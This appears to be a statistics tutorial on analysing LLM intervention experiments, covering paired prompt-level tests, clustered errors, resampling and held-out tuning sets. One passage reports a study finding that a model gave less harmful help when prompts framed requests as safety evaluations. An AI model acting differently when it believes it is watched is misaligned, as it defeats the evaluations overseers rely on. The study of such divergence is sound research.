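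Pairing remains useful even with many repeated answers per request, and Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) derive why in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They retrained VibeThinker-3B, a small open model built for mathematical reasoning, to stop it helping with harmful requests. They then drew eight answers to each of 200 held-out requests from the original and from each retrained version. Their derivation has the same two terms as the formula for one arm. Raising $K$ shrinks only the sampling term, so the variation between requests stays in each model's score. The covariance between models removes part of that variation from the comparison, but only if the analysis keeps all the answers to a request together. Latif and colleagues therefore computed their intervals by resampling whole requests 5,000 times, keeping every model's eight answers with each request.

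Pairing reduces variance more when the two arms rank the prompts more similarly. Miller calculates that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third when two models' true rates have a correlation of 0.5, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and there is no sampling noise. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. The two arms of an intervention experiment are versions of one model, so their scores will probably be at least as strongly correlated, unless the intervention is drastic.

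A reader who has only each arm's standard error and the correlation between their scores can recover the paired standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_0^2 + \mathrm{SE}_1^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_0\,\mathrm{SE}_1.$$

The $r$ here has to be the correlation between the observed prompt means, which sampling noise moves closer to zero. In the running example, the true rates correlate at 0.58, but the observed means correlate at 0.40 with ten samples per prompt and at 0.11 with one. Using 0.58 would give a standard error of 0.020, which is too small.

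### Token probabilities and temperature

For some prompts, a researcher can remove the sampling noise without drawing any samples. If the model must answer YES or NO in its first word, the software can read the probability of each word directly, which gives $p_i$. Miller recommends this wherever the model does not reason in writing before it answers. It is equivalent to unlimited $K$, so it would reduce the paired standard error in the running example to 0.018. If the model writes out its reasoning first, this method does not remove all the sampling noise, because the probability of the verdict depends on which reasoning the model happened to write.

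Lowering the temperature also removes sampling noise, but it can increase the variance between questions and change the average score. In Miller's true/false example, the variance between questions tripled at temperature zero while the average score stayed the same. In his second example, both change. The chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, so the average score is 2/3. At temperature zero, every chance above 1/2 becomes 1 and the rest become 0, so the average rises to 3/4. The variance between questions grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

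Temperature zero distorts an intervention's measured effect in the same way. Suppose steering lowers the chance that the model agrees with one false claim from 0.9 to 0.6, and with another from 0.55 to 0.45. At temperature zero, with one-word answers, the model agrees with the first claim with and without steering, so the measured effect is zero. It agrees with the second claim only without steering, so that smaller effect looks like a complete reversal.

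The small differences that remain at temperature zero can also change a comparison between models. Latif and colleagues twice ran their models at temperature zero with one answer per request. One retrained version's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second. At most one response in a hundred was identical across the two runs, so they switched to eight answers per request at temperature 0.6 for their main comparison.

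### Noise that a whole run shares

All of these formulas assume that answers are independent once the prompt is given. Zhang and colleagues' results provide a check on this assumption. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from four models at temperature 0.7 and reported the gap between each model's best and worst runs, where a run has one answer per prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,187 questions, the gap was 1.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.5 for Ministral 8B. If the 50 answers make up 50 runs, the reported standard errors imply that independent sampling should produce gaps of about 1.2 and 1.5 points, close to the reported gaps.

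For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation predicts a gap of about 1 point, but the reported gap is 10.0. For the 70B version, it predicts 0.8, and the reported gap is 3.9. Random sampling of answers can't plausibly explain these differences. Something probably differed between whole runs, such as a setting, the software or a job that failed partway, but the published numbers aren't enough to identify it.

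A disturbance of this kind can distort the result of an intervention experiment. If the researcher generates all of one arm's answers in one run and all of the other's in another, the whole disturbance becomes part of the measured difference between the arms, and adding prompts or samples won't shrink it. It can cancel if the researcher mixes the two arms' requests in the same run or spreads both arms over several runs.

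### When treating samples as independent goes wrong, and in which direction

For the difference between two arms on the same prompts, the sample-level test uses the variance

$$\frac{B_0 + B_1 + W_0 + W_1}{NK}, \quad\text{where the correct one is}\quad \frac{K\tau^2 + W_0 + W_1}{NK}.$$

The sampling terms are the same in both, so the test's standard error is too small if $K\tau^2$ is greater than $B_0 + B_1$ and too large if $K\tau^2$ is smaller. The test ignores the pairing, which inflates the standard error. It also ignores that repeated answers share one prompt's effect, which shrinks the standard error. Only the second error grows with $K$.

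In the running example, the errors balance at $K = 2.04$ samples per prompt, so with two samples the sample-level test would be almost exactly right, by luck. With ten, its standard error is too small, at 0.018 instead of the correct 0.024.

We can see how this affects false positives by changing the example so that steering has no effect on average. Both arms now have a true rate of 0.30, a between-prompt variance of 0.06 and a within-prompt variance of 0.15, and the effect still varies between prompts with $\tau^2 = 0.04$. The null hypothesis of no average effect is true, so the rejection rate should be 5%.

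| Samples per prompt in each arm | False-positive rate of the sample-level test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

Adding prompts does not help, because $N$ divides both variances and cancels from their ratio. Drawing more samples per prompt, the easiest way to enlarge the experiment, makes this test worse.

If the effect does not vary, the same test rejects in only about 2% of experiments, whatever $K$ is. Its standard error is 18% too large, so it will miss some real effects.

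When the two arms have equal between-prompt variances, the condition for caution is that the correlation between their true rates exceeds $1 - 1/K$. This threshold is 0.9 for ten samples per prompt and 0.99 for a hundred.

Medical statisticians know both directions of the error from trials that recruit patients at several hospitals, where grouping by centre reduces power in some trials and increases it in others. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) explains both results with a single formula for the design effect, $1 + (S-1)\rho$, in which $S$ measures how unevenly the two treatments are spread over the centres. If each centre gives only one treatment, $S$ is roughly the number of patients per centre, and the formula becomes the usual design effect. If every centre gives each treatment to half its patients, $S$ is zero and the design effect falls below 1,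 to $1 - \rho$. In a hypothetical trial with ten centres and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.10, the design effect was 0.91 when the treatment proportions were similar at every centre and 4.28 when each centre gave one treatment.

Prompts play the part of the centres, and a paired experiment puts both arms in each. But Vierron and Giraudeau assume that the treatment works equally well at every centre, so their formula covers only the case in which the sample-level test is too cautious. Letting the effect vary adds a term, and the design effect of a paired comparison becomes

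$$1 - \rho + \frac{K\tau^2}{B_0 + B_1 + W_0 + W_1},$$

with $\rho$ now the between-prompt share of the two arms' combined variance. For the running example this is 0.79 + 1.05, or about 1.83.

The cautious case occurs in practice, as in Latif and colleagues' experiment. The width of each published 95% interval implies a paired standard error, and the published unsafe rates imply the standard error that a sample-level test would use. ES and ESPG are two versions of a method that tries random changes to the weights and follows the directions that score well, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. All figures are in percentage points.

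| Retrained version | Change in unsafe rate | Paired standard error | Standard error with samples treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPG | −5.5 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| ES | −1.7 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| GRPO | −0.2 | 0.89 | 1.27 |

The sample-level standard error is too large for all three, even with eight samples per request. The discrepancy is greatest for GRPO, which left the average unsafe rate almost unchanged. This is probably because GRPO also changed the model's behaviour little on most individual requests, so the effect variance was close to zero. The two standard errors imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.5 if that variance was exactly zero, and a higher one if it wasn't.

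Despite these numbers, the sample-level test is not reliable in general. It is unsafe for interventions that change behaviour a lot on some prompts and not at all on others, and the experimenter cannot know beforehand whether an intervention will do this. Analysing the prompt-level differences avoids the problem because their spread already combines variation in the effect across prompts with sampling noise in the right proportions.

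### Two statements about pooling

Two published recommendations seem to conflict. Miller warns that a standard error pooled over all $KN$ answers is "inconsistent", meaning it does not approach the correct value however much data the researcher collects. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, says a design effect "would correct in the wrong direction" for comparisons between models.

Miller's warning is about one model's score. Whenever the claim is about a population of questions, the questions differ in difficulty and $K$ is greater than 1, the pooled standard error of that score is too small. Pooling is also wrong for the difference between two arms on the same prompts, but whether it makes the standard error too small or too large depends on how $K\tau^2$ compares with $B_0 + B_1$.

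Żatuchin asked four AI models with web search to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in several European cities, and recorded whether each answer named an individual person. Each model answered 120 prompts five times, giving 20 answers per prompt and 2,400 in total. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, giving a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407.

Żatuchin does apply a design effect when he compares one group of prompts with another. Nine English prompts had exact translations into a local language. The models named someone in 36.7% of answers to the English prompts and 15.6% of answers to the translations. A test that treated the 360 answers as independent gave a p-value of 0.0000073, and correcting for the design effect raised it to 0.074. A test on the nine pairs gave 0.095. He concludes that the direction is clear but that nine pairs are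 too few to be conclusive.

For such comparisons, he recommends computing the correlation separately within each group of prompts. Otherwise the difference between the groups counts as variation between prompts, so the correction penalises large effects most. For the prompts about Vilnius, the design effect was 3.83 within groups and 5.35 when he pooled the groups.

Comparisons between models are different because every model answered every prompt. Applying each arm's design effect to such a comparison treats the arms as if they had different prompts. This makes the standard error too large whenever the two arms' true rates are positively correlated, so Żatuchin is right to reject this correction, although his stated reason applies less widely than it seems to. In the running example, the sample-level standard error is 0.018, the correct one is 0.024 and the one with the design effects is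 0.030, so the correction goes in the right direction but too far. It goes in the wrong direction only if the sample-level standard error was already too large, which at five samples per prompt requires an effect variance below a fifth of $B_0 + B_1$.

He tested the models by shuffling the outcomes among the answers to each prompt. That test is exact for the sharp null that the models behave identically on every prompt. It is also more sensitive than pooling, as expected, because it removes the effect of prompt difficulty. For GPT-5.6 Sol against Gemini 3.6 Flash, a pooled test gave a p-value of about $10^{-9}$, and a second method that also compares answers only within prompts gave about $10^{-11}$. Neither within-prompt method accounts for how the gap between two models might change on new prompts.

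GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini probably varied between cities. Sol replied to 140 requests by asking which Dublin, Warsaw or Amsterdam the user meant. It did this in 66 of its 105 answers to Irish prompts and never for the Baltic cities. The size of its lead therefore probably depends in part on which cities are in the list.

Some conclusions about the average still hold. Whatever the effect variance is, the average squared difference between two models' rates on a prompt can't exceed the sum of their overall rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol at 21.8% and Gemini at 9.3%, this caps the standard error over 120 prompts at about 5 points, so the gap of 12.5 points is at least 2.5 standard errors. Gemini's gaps to the other two models are even more secure. But the cap assumes 120 independent prompts, and many of these were rewordings of the same request about the same city, such as "Who's the best" and "Recommend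 a". If the city and trade together form the real cluster, there are far fewer than 120 units, and the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini is no longer guaranteed to be that many standard errors.

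## Tests that treat each prompt as one observation

Averaging each arm's answers to a prompt gives one difference between the arms per prompt, and the researcher then tests whether those differences are centred on zero. An invented example shows how the usual tests do this and why they can disagree. Six prompts each contain a different false claim, and each arm answers each prompt ten times.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
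|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answers, unmodified arm | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreeing answers, modified arm | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Difference in agreement rate | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The average difference is −0.133, and agreement fell on five of the six prompts.

### The paired t-test

The t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which it computes from the spread of the differences themselves:

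$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2.$$

Here $s$ is 0.137, the standard error is 0.056 and $t$ is −2.39. Six differences give only a rough estimate of their spread, so the test compares $t$ with Student's t-distribution with $N-1 = 5$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. To reach the 5% level, $t$ would have to be beyond ±2.57, compared with ±1.96 for the bell curve. The p-value is 0.062, and the 95% interval runs from −0.28 to +0.01.

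The null hypothesis is the average null. The test assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the population, and that either the differences follow a bell curve or there are enough of them for their average to follow one. It allows the intervention's effect to vary between prompts. In the running example, with 122 test prompts, an average difference of −0.08 would give a $t$ of about −3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001.

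### Cluster-robust standard errors

The researcher can also regress the scores of individual answers on an indicator for the arm, then compute a standard error that allows answers to the same prompt to be correlated. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), explains that this method permits any pattern of dependence within a cluster. However, clusters must be independent of each other, and the researcher must know which observations belong to which cluster.

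When every prompt has the same $K$ in both arms, this is almost exactly the paired t-test. The regression coefficient is $\bar d$, and prompt $i$ contributes $(d_i - \bar d)/N$ to its estimated error. Squaring and adding these contributions, then applying the small-sample factor in the most widely used version of the formula, gives

$$\frac{s^2}{N}\times\frac{2NK-1}{2NK-2}.$$

The first factor is the t-test's variance. The second factor raises the standard error by 0.4% for the six prompts and by 0.02% for the running example. MacKinnon and colleagues also describe a jackknife version, which measures how much the estimate changes when the researcher leaves out one cluster at a time. For this balanced design, the jackknife standard error equals the t-test's.

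The null hypothesis is therefore the average null again, but the software can still produce a different result. Many programs compare the test statistic with a normal distribution, which changes the p-value from 0.062 to 0.017. If $K$ varies between prompts, the regression gives more weight to prompts with more answers, so it estimates a different average. In Nadaf's study of emergent misalignment, eight questions supplied more than half of the generations. Adding a separate intercept for each prompt does not change the coefficient, but the usual small-sample factor counts every intercept as an extra parameter, which inflates the standard error by about 40% when there is one answer per arm.

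### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap simulates repeating the experiment by drawing $N$ prompts with replacement from the original $N$. Each drawn prompt keeps all its answers from both arms, which preserves the pairing and the correlation within prompts. The researcher computes the average difference, repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. The test rejects the average null if this interval excludes zero. It assumes that the prompts are independent and numerous enough to represent their population.

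Six prompts are too few for a reliable bootstrap. Resampling them with replacement gives only 46,656 equally likely draws, so one can compute the result exactly instead of simulating it. The interval runs from about −0.22 to −0.03, which excludes zero, and 99% of the resamples have a negative average. These results are too optimistic because the spread of the resampled averages is 9% smaller than the t-test's standard error, and because the method ignores the uncertainty in estimating that spread from six prompts. With 122 prompts, the spread is only 0.4% smaller than the standard error.

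A studentized bootstrap divides each resample's deviation from the original estimate by that resample's own standard error, then uses the distribution of these ratios in place of a standard table. This often helps in small samples if every resample yields a usable standard error.

### Flipping signs

If the intervention has no effect on any prompt, the two arms are interchangeable, and a difference of −0.3 was as likely as +0.3. The sign-flip test tries every combination of plus and minus signs on the observed differences and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average.

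The differences for six prompts have $2^6 = 64$ possible sign patterns. Their sizes add up to 1.0, and the observed total is −0.8. Four patterns give a total of −0.8 or lower, one with all six differences negative and three with a single difference of size 0.1 positive and the rest negative. Four more give +0.8 or higher, so the two-sided p-value is 8/64 = 0.125.

At least two sign patterns, all plus and all minus, reach the most extreme value, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^N$. This is 0.0625 for five prompts and 0.031 for six, so with fewer than six prompts the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large the effect. With 122 prompts there are too many patterns to list, and a random selection suffices. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 or 20,000 random patterns per test.

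The sign-flip test's null hypothesis is that each difference has a distribution symmetric about zero. The sharp null implies this symmetry if both arms have the same $K$, but the average null does not. Suppose steering raises agreement by 0.02 on nine prompts in ten and lowers it by 0.18 on the tenth, and sampling noise is negligible. The average effect is zero, but 53% of experiments with six prompts would contain none of the rare kind. All six differences would then be positive, giving a sign-flip p-value of 0.031. The t-test would also wrongly reject the average null, because six nearly identical differences have a tiny standard error. With many prompts, both tests become approximately valid for the average null, even when the effects are skewed.

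The restricted wild cluster bootstrap is closely related to the sign-flip test. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including it among one's methods in most cases. It usually multiplies each cluster's residuals by +1 or −1 at random. In a balanced experiment on prompts, this flips the sign of $d_i$ and gives the same p-value as the sign-flip test.

### Shuffling answers within a prompt

The last procedure also works with individual answers. For each of the six prompts, it pools the 20 answers and randomly splits them into two groups of ten, then recomputes the average difference across prompts. Each prompt keeps its total number of agreeing answers, which is 13 for prompt 1 and one for prompt 6. 11% of all possible splits give an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed −0.133.

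This tests the part of the sharp null that concerns scores. The test assumes that answers are independent given the prompt, but it assumes nothing about how the researcher chose the prompts. It works even with a single prompt, where the sign-flip test is useless. With one answer per arm, the two tests are identical.

A rejection does not show that the population average changed, because the shuffled data contain sampling noise but no real variation in the effect between prompts. In the previous section's example, where the average effect is zero and the effect variance is 0.04, the shuffle test would reject in about 18% of experiments with ten samples per prompt and about 59% with a hundred. The test is right to reject the sharp null, which is false in that example, but a researcher who then reports an average effect is mistaken.

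Shuffling can also detect effects that cancel out across prompts if the researcher replaces the average difference with the sum of squared prompt-level differences. This sum is large when steering raises agreement on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest. The sign-flip test cannot use this statistic because flipping the sign of a difference leaves its square unchanged.

| Procedure | Null hypothesis | Result for the six prompts |
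|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Average effect is zero | p = 0.062 |
| Cluster-robust error with the bell curve | Average effect is zero | p = 0.017 |
| Bootstrap of whole prompts | Average effect is zero | 95% interval −0.22 to −0.03 |
| Sign flips | Each difference is symmetric about zero | p = 0.125 |
| Shuffling within prompts | No change on any prompt | p = 0.11 |

The two procedures that exclude zero do so because they treat six prompts as a large sample. With a hundred or more prompts, the first four procedures will usually agree closely, and the paired t-test is the easiest to explain and check.

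### Logistic mixed models

Scores of 0 and 1 invite a model built for them. A logistic mixed model describes the log-odds of agreement, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, on prompt $i$ as

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{agree}) = \beta_0 + u_i + (\beta_1 + v_i)\,x,$$

where $x$ is 1 in the modified arm and 0 otherwise. The random intercept $u_i$ lets the model agree with some claims more readily than others. The random slope $v_i$ lets the intervention work better on some prompts than on others. Researchers usually assume that both follow bell curves across prompts, and they test whether $\beta_1$ is zero.

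Leaving out $v_i$ assumes that the intervention shifts the log-odds equally on every prompt. If that were true, a thousand answers to a few prompts would determine the effect almost perfectly, so the fitted model understates the uncertainty when the effect varies between prompts. The error is easy to calculate in a linear version of the model. With random intercepts only, the standard error in the running example is about 0.016, when it should be 0.024. If the average effect is zero and the effect variance is 0.04, this model rejects as often as the shuffle test, 18% of the time with ten samples and 59% with a hundred. Here those rejections are false positives, because the analyst is testing the average effect.

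Including the slope solves this in principle, but it is hard to estimate how much the effect varies across only a handful of prompts. Software often estimates the slope variance as exactly zero, which makes the fitted model the same as the intercept-only model.

An average effect of zero in log-odds can also be a nonzero average effect in rates. If agreement falls from 50% to 40% on one prompt and rises from 2% to 3% on another, the changes nearly cancel in log-odds, but the mean rate falls by 4.5 percentage points. Researchers making claims about agreement rates should convert the model's estimates back into rates or analyse the differences in rates directly.

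### Too few clusters

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used two benchmarks to measure how resampling whole clusters becomes less reliable as the number of clusters falls. The first, GSM-Symbolic, generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from each template. Qiu drew 100 problems at a time from fewer and fewer templates and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the model's score on the full pool. The second, SWE-bench Verified, takes its programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time.

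| Clusters in the sample | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|
| 50 templates | 97% |
| 20 templates | 93% |
| 10 templates | 85% |
| 8 repositories | 91% |
| 4 repositories | 82% |
| 2 repositories | 53% |
| 1 repository | 0% |

With one repository, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has zero width. Choosing repositories with equal probability also shifts the average score on SWE-bench by 3 to 4 points, which causes part of the shortfall there.

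Qiu's remedy was to estimate the intraclass correlation on separate data and multiply the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples from both benchmarks. It worked less well for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage there was only 76% with ten templates. These results are for the score of a single system. For a difference between two arms, the effect variance would have to be estimated from separate data instead.

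Economists have studied the same weakness for longer. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) simulates policies that take effect in some regions and not others. When there were few clusters, standard tests rejected true null hypotheses too often, and in many cases far too often. Tests using jackknife standard errors were always much better, but they could also reject far too often when few clusters were treated. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, report similar gains when clusters are few or very unequal in size.

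An experiment that runs both arms on every prompt avoids the problem of few treated clusters, and with equal $K$ the paired t-test already uses the jackknife standard error. But if the behaviour is rare, only a few prompts provide information about the intervention, so 20 prompts may be only as informative as six.

### Twenty items and a rare behaviour

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models respond differently to a request when the prompt presents it as part of a safety evaluation. They used 20 items, each in two wordings, and introduced each wording in three ways, as an internal safety evaluation, a live user interaction or a standalone request. Each model answered every combination seven times, for a total of 840 answers per model.

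OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave harmful help in 10 of 280 answers under the evaluation introduction and in 20 of 280 under the live-user one. Burnat and Davidson tested this difference with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, treating each item as one observation. This is essentially a sign-flip test on the ranks of the per-item differences. Fourteen items showed no difference, and the other six had fewer harmful answers under the evaluation introduction.

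The reported p-value is 0.024. With six non-zero differences, the smallest p-value an exact test can give is 2/64, or 0.031, so the reported figure presumably comes from a normal approximation. The exact p-value would still be below 5%, but it would have been at least 0.0625 if one of the six items had gone the other way. One item accounted for 29 of the model's 48 harmful answers across the three introductions. When a second judge model scored the same answers, the counts changed from 10 and 20 to 38 and 45. The direction was the same, but the gap shrank from ten answers to seven.

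A second result compares this model with the base model it was trained from. Replacing the standalone introduction with the evaluation one raised the base model's rate of harmful help from 19.6% to 26.1% but lowered the trained model's from 6.4% to 3.6%. To test whether training had changed the effect of the introduction, Burnat and Davidson fitted a logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item. The interaction coefficient was −0.988 with a standard error of 0.440, which gives a p-value of 0.025 under a normal distribution. A studentized bootstrap that resampled whole items gave a p-value of 0.18.

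They kept 0.025 as the primary figure because some resamples contained almost no harmful answers in one of the conditions, which made the standard errors unstable. They describe this as a known weakness of the bootstrap for rare outcomes and note that 99.5% of the resamples kept the negative sign.

The weakness is real, but it is a poor reason to trust the smaller p-value. A p-value of 0.18 means that about 175 of the 974 usable resamples had a studentized value more extreme than the observed one, and more than 48 would have been enough to lose significance at the 5% level. A quarter of the resamples had standard errors of 0.73 or more, but dividing by a large standard error makes a studentized value smaller, so those resamples probably did not cause the excess. The original regression also relies on 20 items and the same few harmful answers, so its standard error is suspect for much the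 same reason. Burnat and Davidson accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they describe 20 items as the lower limit of what clustered standard errors can handle and plan to make the regression the primary analysis only from 480 items.

Agreement in sign across the resamples is weaker evidence of an effect than it seems. In the six-prompt example, 99% of the resamples had a negative average, but the t-test gave a p-value of 0.062 and the sign-flip test gave 0.125.

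Even a modest correction, replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution on 19 degrees of freedom, raises the p-value from 0.025 to about 0.037. For the corresponding interaction on refusals, which were plentiful, the same correction raises the p-value from 0.050 to about 0.065, close to the bootstrap's 0.062. The two methods give less similar p-values for the rare outcome.

Burnat and Davidson also cite a Bayesian logistic model as support. Its uncertainty about the interaction is about a quarter smaller than the clustered regression's for harmful help, and more than 40% smaller for refusals. They attribute the difference partly to the model's assumptions about the items and partly to a numerical approximation. Even with an exact calculation, the model would tend to understate the uncertainty because it has random intercepts but no random slopes.

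A better argument for keeping the p-value of 0.025 is that the researchers had chosen this regression in advance as the test of the interaction. Switching tests after seeing both results would create a different problem. But a p-value from a planned test can still be inaccurate, and the evidence supports a probable direction without firmly rejecting the null. The researchers could have avoided the unstable logistic fits by subtracting the base model's change in harmful answers from the trained model's change for each item, then applying a t-test and a sign-flip test to the 20 differences.

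### The case against normal approximations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions should not rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In their simplest simulation, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 yes-or-no questions. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

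The failure is clearest when a behaviour never occurs. If a model gives no harmful answers to 20 questions, the estimated standard error of its harmful-answer rate is zero, and the normal interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 0% to 16%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely, which here runs from 0.1% to 16%. They find the Clopper–Pearson interval, also designed for proportions, safe but wider than necessary.

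All these intervals assume independent questions, so a researcher using them cannot count ten answers to each of 122 prompts as 1,220 questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered data in which each task's success rate varied around an overall rate. Ordinary and clustered standard errors both gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. The only method with the right coverage at every sample size was a Bayesian model that estimates the overall rate and the spread between tasks together.

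The Bayesian method did better partly because of how the simulations were set up. When a simulation draws its true values from the same distribution that a Bayesian method starts from, the method's average coverage is correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried mismatched distributions, and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals. The clustered interval they tested used the normal distribution's 1.96 and had no small-sample correction. Calculated the same way, the interval for the six prompts would run from −0.23 to −0.03, which excludes zero, while the paired t-test's interval includes it. Their simulations are a good reason to distrust this kind of clustered interval, but are less informative about the t-test on prompt averages.

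Their methods also do not cover the usual intervention experiment, which collects several answers per prompt, say ten, in both arms. The clustered model can treat each prompt as a task with repeated answers, but only for one arm. Their model for comparing two systems on the same questions accounts for the pairing, but allows only one yes-or-no outcome per system per question. Fitting the clustered model to each arm separately and subtracting the results would ignore the pairing. A Bayesian logistic model with random intercepts and slopes would cover the whole design, but would require further assumptions about how effects vary.

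### When a larger cluster changes nothing

Gao and colleagues give an example in which the choice of cluster did not matter. They built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters and tested whether the vector pushed the model towards the original meaning or the original letter. Averaged over four models, the push towards the letter was stronger than the push towards the meaning under all five reassignments.

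Gao and colleagues used test items that were pairs of scenarios with the same setting and behaviour, such as cooking food on a boat, which a chef is expected to do but an engineer is not supposed to do. Several pairs could share a setting and behaviour, so pairs were not fully independent. Gao and colleagues computed intervals by resampling pairs, and again by resampling whole groups of pairs with the same setting and behaviour. Resampling groups widened the intervals by average factors of 1.09, 1.21 and 1.30 in three sets of analyses. It changed none of the 63 decisions about whether an interval excluded zero, and none of 24 more in a separate analysis.

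A factor of 1.30 is equivalent to losing about 40% of the sample, which could easily overturn a borderline result. Here, though, the letter's log-probability advantage over the meaning ranged from 1.95 to 4.04 across the reassignments, and no interval extended more than about 0.06 to either side. The groups were also small. In the separate analysis, 1,532 pairs fell into 1,392 groups, so most groups held a single pair and there was little correlation within groups to account for.

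The resampling treats the four models as fixed. In a larger test that also varied option order and label type, three models followed the letter more than the meaning, while Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite, with an interval well away from zero. Resampling scenarios, in pairs or in groups, cannot show how common Qwen2.5-7B's pattern would be among other models.

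## Separate prompts for tuning, calibration and testing

The tests in the previous section assume that the researcher decided what to test before seeing the differences. Usually the researcher must first make choices, such as which layer to steer, how strongly to steer it, and how to score the answers. If they pick the options that give the best results on the test prompts, those results will be partly due to luck, and the test will overstate the evidence for an effect. Using separate prompts to make these choices avoids this problem.

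### What each set may decide

In the running example, the 300 prompts form three sets, defined by the decisions each may inform.

| Set | Prompts | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 79 | The steering vector, its layer and strength, the scoring rule, and the variance estimates used for planning |
| Calibration | 99 | The reference scores for a conformal check, and nothing else |
| Test | 122 | The reported effect, its interval and its p-value |

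A conformal check measures how unusual a new score is by ranking it among reference scores. The ranking is valid only if the reference prompts are exchangeable with new ones, and tuning prompts are not, because the researcher picked the settings that did well on them.

"Calibration split" can mean either the prompts that supply these reference scores or the prompts on which a researcher chooses the intervention's strength. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the second sense, calling the range of strengths at which a steered model still writes coherent text its "calibrated" window. From here on, calibration prompts are only those that supply reference scores, and any prompt that helps to choose a strength is a tuning prompt.

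### The best of 20 settings that do nothing

Suppose the researcher tries 20 combinations of layer and strength, and none of them changes the average agreement rate. Each raises agreement on some prompts and lowers it on others, with the running example's effect variance of 0.04 and sampling noise of 0.03. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so on 79 tuning prompts the best setting appears to lower agreement by

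$$1.87 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.04 + 0.03}{79}} \approx 0.056.$$

The real effect in the running example is 0.08, so a search through useless settings would produce an apparent reduction about 70% as large. If the researcher then tested the selected setting on the same 79 prompts as though it were the only candidate, the reduction would be statistically significant in about 40% of such searches.

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings, from 0.035 with five to 0.075 with a hundred. Taking more samples per prompt reduces it only to 0.042, because the effect still varies between prompts. If the settings changed no prompt, sampling noise alone would produce a bias of 0.036.

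These figures assume that the settings' errors are independent, which is rarely true. The same vector at two similar strengths has nearly the same effect on each prompt, so the choice of prompts tends to raise or lower both estimates together. An error that all settings share does not affect which one scores highest. If the errors of every pair of settings have correlation $r$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, which reduces 0.056 to 0.039 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.018 at 0.9. Comparing all 20 settings with a single set of answers from the unmodified model also correlates their errors, because every comparison includes the noise in those answers. This alone lowers the bias to 0.049.

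Testing on unused prompts removes the bias, regardless of how many settings were tried or how strongly they were correlated. A setting's error on the test prompts is independent of its error on the tuning prompts, so a setting that was chosen because it got lucky in tuning is no more likely to get lucky in testing. On average, the test result equals the chosen setting's true effect, which is zero here. The researcher may still have chosen a mediocre setting.

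Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, report how much a search over settings can gain and how much of that gain remains on held-out templates. They steered models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Each question offers two people or groups and an option such as "cannot be determined". They split the question templates into one half for fitting and one for evaluation, and compared three settings in seven categories: a default, the setting chosen by their selection procedure, and an "oracle", apparently the setting that did best on the evaluation half. The outcome is the change in the share of stereotyped answers among items where the model named a group, multiplied by the proportion of items where it still named one.

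| Category | Default | Selected | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.018 | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Religion | +0.006 | −0.013 | −0.024 |
| Gender identity | +0.149 | −0.164 | −0.184 |
| Disability status | −0.277 | −0.668 | −0.668 |
| Nationality | −0.019 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
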